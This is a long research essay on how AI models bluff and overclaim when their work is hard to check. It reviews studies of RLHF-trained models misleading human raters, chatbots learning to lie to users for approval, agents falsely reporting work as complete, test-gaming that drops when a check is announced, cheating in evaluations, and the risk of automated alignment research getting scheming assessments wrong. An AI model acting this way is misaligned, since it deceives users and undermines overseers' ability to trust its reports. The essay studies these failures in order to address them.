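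Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-in. On the reading task, this smaller rise was partly because training did not reward the model for arguing well, so its arguments were weak and often left evaluators unsure.

### A story that the reward model never saw

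The result was alarming because Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Earlier experiments had produced misleading models by instructing them to deceive or by building flaws into the reward, but here a normal procedure seemed to have done so by accident.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the procedure was normal. They reran the reading task with the original code and the general reward model, and the training reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

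This may be because neither reward model received the story that the question was about. According to the code, each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the story.

The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not. The model therefore usually had to guess, and because its judge couldn't tell a good guess from a bad one, the model could learn little except how to argue plausibly.

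Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment. They gave both models the whole story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In contrast to the original result, accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. (The training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%.)

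Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They repaired one of the three versions of the experiment, and only once, because each run took about three days on eight large graphics processors. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong.

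They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. They didn't retrain a programming model. In the version of their critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025, they wrote they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

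### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They point to earlier research in which human judges also had to assess arguments about a text they couldn't read in full. They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly truncates its inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception, but they still call the result unintended.

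Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier research had help, including a tool that checked whether quotations came from the text. They also object that the published paper mentions neither the missing story nor the truncation.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Raters often judge work without reading everything it depends on, and a reward model that is given none of the story is an extreme version of that. But raters' limits don't justify cutting the story short for the model being trained, since a developer who wanted correct answers about a text would give the model the whole text. Readers who took "standard" to mean that ordinary RLHF had this effect were misled about how unusual the conditions were.

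### What survives of the result

The human measurements still stand, since Chandna and colleagues didn't challenge them. The human evaluators had the full story, which the reward models did not, but they had only three minutes to use it. Arguments that training had shaped to please the reward models fooled these people too, even though they could have looked up the answer. So a model that learns to persuade one judge can also persuade a better-informed one.

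The flaws that Chandna and colleagues found placed the reward model at an extreme evaluator distance. When the reward model had no evidence, training improved the arguments but did not change accuracy. When it had the whole story, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. At first sight, the two experiments together support the central claim better than the original did alone, because they suggest that the reward model's access to evidence determines what the trained model learns.

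However, Chandna and colleagues ran one more version, in which they kept the new base model and their other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected. But these conditions did not bring back the earlier reward hacking, by which they mean the training reward going up while true accuracy goes down.

Two details make this harder to interpret. Accuracy that starts near chance on a two-choice question has little room to fall, and a model could become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Only a human study could detect that change. The new instructions also described a quotation checker, which marked each quotation as genuine or not. If the checker stayed on when the stories were shortened, the reward model still had one way to check answers, because the checker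 would have exposed invented quotations.

A more basic problem is that both teams either hid the story from both the model and its judge or showed it to both. A model without the information it needs won't learn to give the right answer, however carefully its judge checks. The rise to 72% therefore combines the effects of a better-informed judge and a better-informed model. To separate them, researchers would have to give the model the whole story and hide it only from the reward model. That case is also more worrying in practice, because the reward would have to train the model away from a right answer it could have given.

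Wen and colleagues also trained a model with true correctness as the reward. It presumably received the same shortened inputs, yet it misled people far less. This is some evidence that the source of the reward mattered, and not only the information missing from the inputs.

The original reading result is best described as learned bluffing, because the model usually had no basis for its answer and presented it with confident, invented support. The experiment doesn't show that the model knew the answer was wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the trained programming model's internal activity. The method they used had detected almost all the bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own model it did little better than chance. The deception may have been harder to find, or the model may have had no internal sign of an error because it took the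 program to be correct.

### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues accept in general that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much this happens when the feedback comes from paid raters. Carroll had already studied a different source of feedback, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies get these ratings free and have commercial reasons to want the satisfaction they measure.

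In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on the approval of users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentions the error. Over a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

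This case is very similar to that of the agent with the silent log. It also involves delay, because a real traveller would discover the missing ticket, but only after pressing the button.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the lying by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In another setting, where users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist, adding standard safety data throughout training did little to reduce harmful behaviour. The safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total in some runs.

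In that setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A check of the model's average behaviour would have missed this, and standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

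The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that models find such strategies when users reward them, but not how often real users do. The therapy case depends most on those instructions and the booking case least, because even sensible users can't see a hidden error.

Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters should be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a conversation with a user contains clues about that person. Evidence from user feedback therefore can't simply replace the missing evidence about raters.

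### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some evidence came from real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. Sycophancy is also broader than bluffing, since a model can flatter someone without claiming to know anything. Still, unlike the reading experiment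 and the simulated users, the incident is an example of a reward failing in a widely used product without anyone designing it to fail.

OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users who give a thumbs-up right after reading advice can judge only how it sounds, and someone whom the model has encouraged to quit a job may need months to find out whether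 the advice was good.

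## What current models do when their work is hard to check

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and simplified or simulated feedback. Developers publish little about how they grade their leading models' work, so outsiders have to start from how those models behave. The most useful cases come from agents that spend hours on software or research and then report what they did. Such an agent bluffs when it claims its work is more complete or more successful than the record of its actions supports. A user could catch this by reading the whole record, but that would take much of the time the agent saves.

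### One experienced user's account

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents large, difficult projects. The agents often stopped early and said they had finished. They tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and they played down problems in their reports. This happened mostly on large tasks, tasks other than ordinary programming, and tasks whose results no program could easily check.

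In one case he asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report described the old versions as kept for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

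Models usually answered direct questions honestly, but Greenblatt almost never saw one volunteer that it might have done a poor job. He writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, although they sometimes produced a required statement that the work was complete when it wasn't.

This account comes from one experienced user, mostly covers Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6, and includes few numbers. He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. A grader who can't easily tell whether the difficult part is missing may prefer a report that skips it to one that shows a failure. In his view, the models have learned many small habits that make their work look successful, rather than a single plan to deceive.

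He also discusses other causes. A model may be unable to do the task or to notice that it has failed. It may also be running out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before reaching that limit. But Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop well short of it, and a lack of room doesn't explain why the reports left out the missing work. His use is also unusual, because he often leaves agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

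### How often reports go beyond the work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models reviewing tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security problems. They made sure that all the files fit in each model's context window, so the window's size could not explain any overclaiming. The researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, then compared its report with the record of what it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

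Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In about 53% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unopened files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest than less capable ones, which is evidence against limited ability being the main cause of misleading reports.

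Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew there was more to check.

These rates come from only five tasks. The researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly on Claude Opus. The worst cases are much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for overselling in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases, which were flagrant or had serious consequences, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that did the study. This supports the suspicion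 that unusual use makes the problem more visible, though the figures leave out milder overselling.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers 20,574 sessions and counts a problem only when the developer objected to something the agent did. By that measure, problems became rarer overall, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work grew. This count misses false reports that the developer believed, so it is least reliable when the work is hardest to check.

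### Three possible explanations

Models may cut corners where they predict nobody will notice. They may instead report success regardless of who is reading, because such reports earned reward in training. Or they may wrongly judge their work to be finished.

If a model responds to who is checking, it should act differently when told to expect a better check. If it misjudges its work, it should stand by a false claim when asked about it, and the reasoning it writes while working should contain the same mistake as its report. A habit learned in training is harder to identify, because the decisive experiment would be to train copies of the same model under different graders. More than one explanation can be true, since training may have taught a model to pay attention to its graders.

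### Announcing a better check

Experiments from August 2026 studied task gaming, in which an AI agent appears to complete a task but doesn't. They mainly tested one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one task, the model had to add an automatic check for a certain kind of error to a software project, then make sure its own work passed. The project already contained 258 such errors. The model left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, typically setting up a weaker check than the instructions required instead.

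The researchers then added a warning that a grader would inspect the check and that the model would have to start again if it failed. They varied only the description of the grader. Gaming fell more when the grader was described as a senior engineer who maintained the code than when it was described as a simple text-matching script. In its written reasoning, the model guessed at what the grader would look at. The difference in gaming doesn't prove that the model was weighing its chances of getting caught, because mentioning a senior engineer might also have led it to read its instructions more strictly.

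A second task gives cleaner evidence. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a page of charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the charts looked. The automatic test for both conditions was out of service. In two of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by changing how the charts looked, noted that nothing would catch this, and declared the work ready.

The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from a point shortly before the model decided to cheat. When they inserted a notice that the missing test was back in service, the gaming disappeared. A similar notice that the test was still out of service made little difference, so the model was responding to the news about the test and not just to the interruption. This is strong evidence that the prospect of a check can change what a model does, but it comes from one run of one model, and the behaviour was rare to begin with.

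Another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gamed its task steadily less as the researchers told it that the grader would examine more of its work. After it had gamed the task, they asked whether the work was complete and correct. Its written reasoning acknowledged a problem 92% of the time but its answer did so only 33% of the time, a gap that misjudgement can't explain.

The reward for an honest failure also affected how often DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated. In an artificial programming exercise, one of the six tests was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by cheating. It cheated more when it got credit only for passing every test than when it got credit for each test it passed. Partial credit works here like a higher reward for a hedged answer in the consultant's calculation.

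### When a model talks itself into success

In another run of the chart task, the computer was busy with other work and the loading times varied between 164 and 811 milliseconds. None was below 150. DeepSeek v4 Pro treated the measurements as unreliable, which was reasonable. It then added up some rough estimates of its own, arrived at about 149, and reported success.

The researchers restarted this run too. Without a notice that the test was back in force, the model declared the work ready in 73 of 96 restarts. With the notice, it did so in 55 of 57. The test did not seem to deter the model, which wrote that it would try again if the work failed. The same notice had stopped the gaming in the other run, but here it did not stop the model from declaring the work ready. A model that has wrongly concluded that it succeeded has no reason to expect a check to fail it. Announcing a check therefore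 won't make it more honest, though the check itself would still catch the mistake.

Models can misjudge their own accuracy without any motive to bluff. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The researchers also wrote a test with adjustable difficulty. A model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probabilities from US life tables.

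| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year either way | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years either way | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were far too confident when the question was hard and not confident enough when it was easy. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people. It can arise without any reward for confidence, so graders may not be the cause of a model's overconfidence on hard tasks. Suppose an adviser can't tell easy questions from hard ones and claims to be 70% sure of every answer. If the adviser gets 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, that 70% is 20 points too low on the easy questions and 20 points too high on the hard ones.

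*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar shift in twelve models, using an estimate of success based on how much effort a task would take. For every model, this estimate was higher relative to the model's real accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones, although Claude's estimate stayed below its accuracy on both.

On the life-expectancy test, models that reason at length before answering judged their own accuracy much better than the others did. The five in the study were 53.5% confident on average, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. The other six were 66.5% confident, with a 52.8% chance of being right. Newer models that also reason before answering may therefore misjudge their accuracy on short questions less than the overall averages suggest. Michael and colleagues did not test whether such models can judge a day's work equally well.

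If agents overclaimed only through random error, they would also undersell some of their work. Greenblatt's experience suggests that they mostly err by overstating their success, but he didn't count the errors. Smyth and colleagues didn't count reports that understated a review, which would help to distinguish random error from bias.

### What agents leave out of their reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a new method for training language models, a problem whose answer nobody could simply look up. Each agent got 3,000 hours of GPU time, and the researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5's method did not help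 at all.

Both models reported better results than their work justified. They repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the true average, and the best of ten about 1.5.

The records show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of its results, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work. Few of these statements were false, so a reader would have to repeat much of the analysis to find the problem. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models cheated on purpose, were confused or behaved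 incoherently. The models' records are evidence against simple ignorance, but the study doesn't show whether a stricter reader would have got a more honest report.

Carnegie Mellon University researchers found integrity problems in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Their work suggests that checking only the finished manuscript has limits.

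The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find hidden codes by hacking into simulated computer systems, within rules about what they may attack. It asked models directly about their conduct in these tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. This covers more than bluffing, because a model can break a rule and openly say so. Every model AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat some of the time. In one test that had accidentally become impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

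The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding. But some had considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then done it anyway. In many other cases, the reasoning didn't mention the cheating, so AISI can't tell whether the model misunderstood or knowingly cheated.

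The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. It also warned that cheating can spoil measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), which runs such measurements, did not consider its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. According to AISI, cheating had significantly affected that evaluation.

### Evidence for a habit learned in training

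The August 2026 experiments also tested 20 models in several situations where an honest report would have mentioned a problem, such as tests that could not run. Many models gave misleading reports, yet their written reasoning usually contained no plan to mislead. Just before a misleading report, a model typically wrote that it would now summarise what it had done. The researchers suggest this may be a habit that training against reward models has strengthened. The absence of a plan would fit that explanation, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its behaviour.

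If bluffing is a general habit, models that bluff in conversation should also cheat as agents. The researchers asked the same 20 models for the right command in a software tool that does not exist. Models that often invented one also tended to cheat in the programming exercise with the wrong test. However, the correlation came from the models at the two extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. Models from the same company also had similar results, so the correlation may only reflect that some developers work harder on both problems. A different test of overconfidence, which the researchers consider cleaner, gave only a moderate and inconclusive correlation with cheating.

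The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that its 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which the company said reduced the problem. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review tests came out after that change, yet 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Either the effect of the change didn't carry over to long reviews, or other parts of training counteracted it.

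Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways such a habit could form, but tested neither. The first is the familiar problem of a grader who sees a convincing summary and can't tell that the work is missing. The second could happen even with a grader who is hard to fool. If the training tasks were short enough, models may always have done the work they reported. The rewards would then have been accurate, but would never have taught the models to prefer doing the work over saying it was done. The habit would appear only when a user asked for a long, tedious job.

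This second account matters for the central claim because, if it is right, models could bluff even when the grader had the correct answers throughout training. Better checking of the same short tasks would not help. Developers would need to add tasks on which models tend to stop early, and check the work on those.

### Signs of change in newer models

Developers now look for this behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe how the models were tested, include a measure of false claims that a task is complete. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists exaggerated claims of success among the problems found when people use the model for coding. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without checking them.

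In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to use such helpers. With helpers, the agents were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, they hid this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model. A main agent may believe a helper's false report, but that can't fully explain the result, because the GPT models were misleading almost every time even without helpers.

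Models that improve on one problem don't always improve on the others. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, though he had also started giving it harder tasks. He expects the behaviour he saw to become much less common within a year, but to persist where even experts struggle to check the work. In Epoch AI's research task, GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the two models in the main test, based its solution on the published human method without mentioning it.

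Newer models can also still fail at many tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The clearest sign of progress comes from a small, tentative study of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tests designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in one of the tests where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line telling the model that the test measured behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%.

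Fable 5.2 may therefore have scored well partly because it recognised that some of the other tests were tests. It seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5. The automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. peralice at first thought these flags were wrong because the model's descriptions of the solutions sounded fine, but on closer inspection the numbers in the descriptions did not match those in the code.

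## What to expect as tasks outgrow their raters

Developers are giving AI agents longer and harder jobs, and some of the results are already too long for anyone to read. Even if evaluators reward confidence when they can't find out the truth, bluffing won't necessarily get worse with each more capable model, because evaluator distance depends on how hard an answer is to check, and an answer that was very hard to produce can be easy to check. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But a model can write a page in seconds on whether a country should join a currency union, and economists may still disagree about the question twenty years later.

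In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, regardless of the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 tasks wrong, and its evaluator accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, so 7 wrong answers get through. A stronger model gets only 20 wrong. If the evaluator still misses a tenth of them, 2 get through. If its mistakes are so hard to spot that the evaluator misses half, 10 get through, which is more than with the weaker model but a smaller share of all accepted answers (11% compared with 19%). A more capable model can therefore leave an evaluator with more hidden mistakes, but only if checking gets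 much worse.

Whether that happens depends largely on when the truth comes out.

| When evaluators can learn the truth | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A formal proof, a sum | Making sure the check covers the right question |
| After later events | A forecast, software in daily use | Waiting, and having few results to learn from |
| Not for years, if ever | Whether a research plan will make future AI systems safe | Experts disagree, or share the same mistake |

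### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by one of its internal models. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. This is very weak evidence that machine checking keeps errors out, because about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error would more likely than not have occurred among them by chance.

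More capable AI has made mathematics easier to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how proof-checkers also let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately, and combine the solutions knowing that each is correct.

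In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture. Their proof shows how far the ability to produce an answer can exceed a reader's ability to check it. The Lean proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleep, but a computer can check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

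People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right claim. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns whole numbers greater than zero. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct but allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But if a mistake made the statement too easy instead, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

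A specialist can spot the slip about zero straight away, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and the best evidence that they are right is that the proof worked.

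In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who trusts a paper because it comes with Lean code, without checking what the code proves, is relying on a sign of quality, much as a hurried rater relies on tone.

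### Forecasts and working software

Nobody can check a forecast of next year's inflation until the year is over. Similarly, an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault may earn a good grade at first, but people who use the program will notice that it still doesn't work. A quick trial also showed Greenblatt that something was wrong with the program Opus 4.5 was supposed to have converted.

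The correct answer may still become known too late to affect the reward. Carlsmith points out that training on distant outcomes is slow and that examples can be scarce. A developer who asks a model for a thousand one-year forecasts has to wait a year before training on any of the results. If many of those forecasts depend on whether there is a recession, the results also contain much less information than a thousand independent ones would.

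Waiting doesn't settle every practical question either. The company that merged its sales offices never learned whether the merger had helped.

### Research that has to work the first time

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often has no such test. One leading proposal is to give more and more of this research to AI agents, so that each generation of models helps establish that the next one is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), four researchers at AISI, argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

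Bowkis and colleagues consider the task of estimating how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about whether the next model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed.

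Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes in this work to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so alerting the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

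An assessment can be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose, for example, that a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. It takes ten tests, which a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass them all, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 17%. More tests based on that assumption can't lower it below one in six.

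Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training. The mathematics manuscripts were a small example of what can follow, since one error led to the withdrawal of three papers.

People won't necessarily believe everything the agents produce. Researchers who know that much AI-generated work is sloppy may give each paper so little weight that a million of them count for no more than a few thousand human papers. They would then learn slowly instead of becoming overconfident. Discounting works well against sloppy individual papers, but less well against shared assumptions. A reader could discount each test so heavily that ten passes left the correct figure of 17%. With the same discount, a hundred passes would leave a chance of about one in nine million, when the correct figure would still be about 17%.

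Science usually recovers from mistakes because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may learn of the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

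Outside reviewers may also lack information that the developer has. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's latest assessment of the risks from its own models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators. Greater access would give reviewers the missing information, but it can't show them how a future model will behave.

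Some alignment research can be checked quickly. Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can find ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception. The agents' best method against deception improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the model less capable, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit that required the model to behave well over several turns of conversation. A method that merely exploited weaknesses in the benchmarks would probably have failed that audit.

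Carlsmith expects such experimental work to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. He hopes that AI agents can do much of it and that some of it will produce better ways to judge the rest. The experiment supports the first step of that plan. It does not show how anyone would judge whether a method that works on a model 4.5 times as large will still work on one far more capable than its evaluators.

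### Whether customers will force a fix

AI companies lose money when their products do bad work, so they have a reason to deal with bluffing. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. People want AI to design products, plan businesses and search for cancer treatments, all of which are hard to evaluate. Companies that want to sell this work will put a lot of effort into telling good work from bad, and alignment research could use the methods they find.

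He also warns that while a company can repeat an ordinary training run spoiled by a flaw, it may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety assessment. The methods may also arrive too late, after AI has greatly accelerated its own development. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Progress in philosophy and in predicting the distant future has been much less clear than in the experimental sciences.

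One reply to Carlsmith is that customers rarely need to evaluate the work because they can see the results. A shop owner who can't judge a marketing plan can still refuse to pay until sales go up. This makes companies more likely to fix flaws that show up in results. But it also removes much of the reassurance, because companies could make a lot of money this way without learning to judge work that has no visible result.

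Carlsmith anticipated part of this reply when he pointed out that training on distant outcomes is slow. The answer is that people landed on the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings, so a sufficiently capable AI might also succeed at long projects without training on them. But for customers to benefit, the AI's motivation to do the job properly would also have to carry over from short tasks to long ones. Smyth and colleagues found agents passing off unfinished reviews as complete, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

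Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that the behaviour he had seen, such as overselling and stopping early, would be greatly reduced within a year, or would at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He put the chance that it would almost completely disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for 2027 models as his were for 2026 models. He was more confident that models would stop abandoning tasks early than that they would stop overselling their work.

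He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't test the answer, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work. He thought companies could fix the problem where it costs them money without fixing it on these tasks. For example, they could collect better training data only for tasks that matter to AI development, or concentrate on goals they can easily measure. Methods that made good behaviour carry over from easy tasks to hard ones would help much more, but he doubted that they would do much against a scheming model.

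Some of the work that Greenblatt calls hard to check may become easier to check with time. A strategy memo that nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, and companies already receive complaints from users weeks after the work was done. Such delayed feedback is useful for business advice and software. It helps much less with the work that concerns him most, because two more years may not be enough to tell whether a plan for alignment research is any good.

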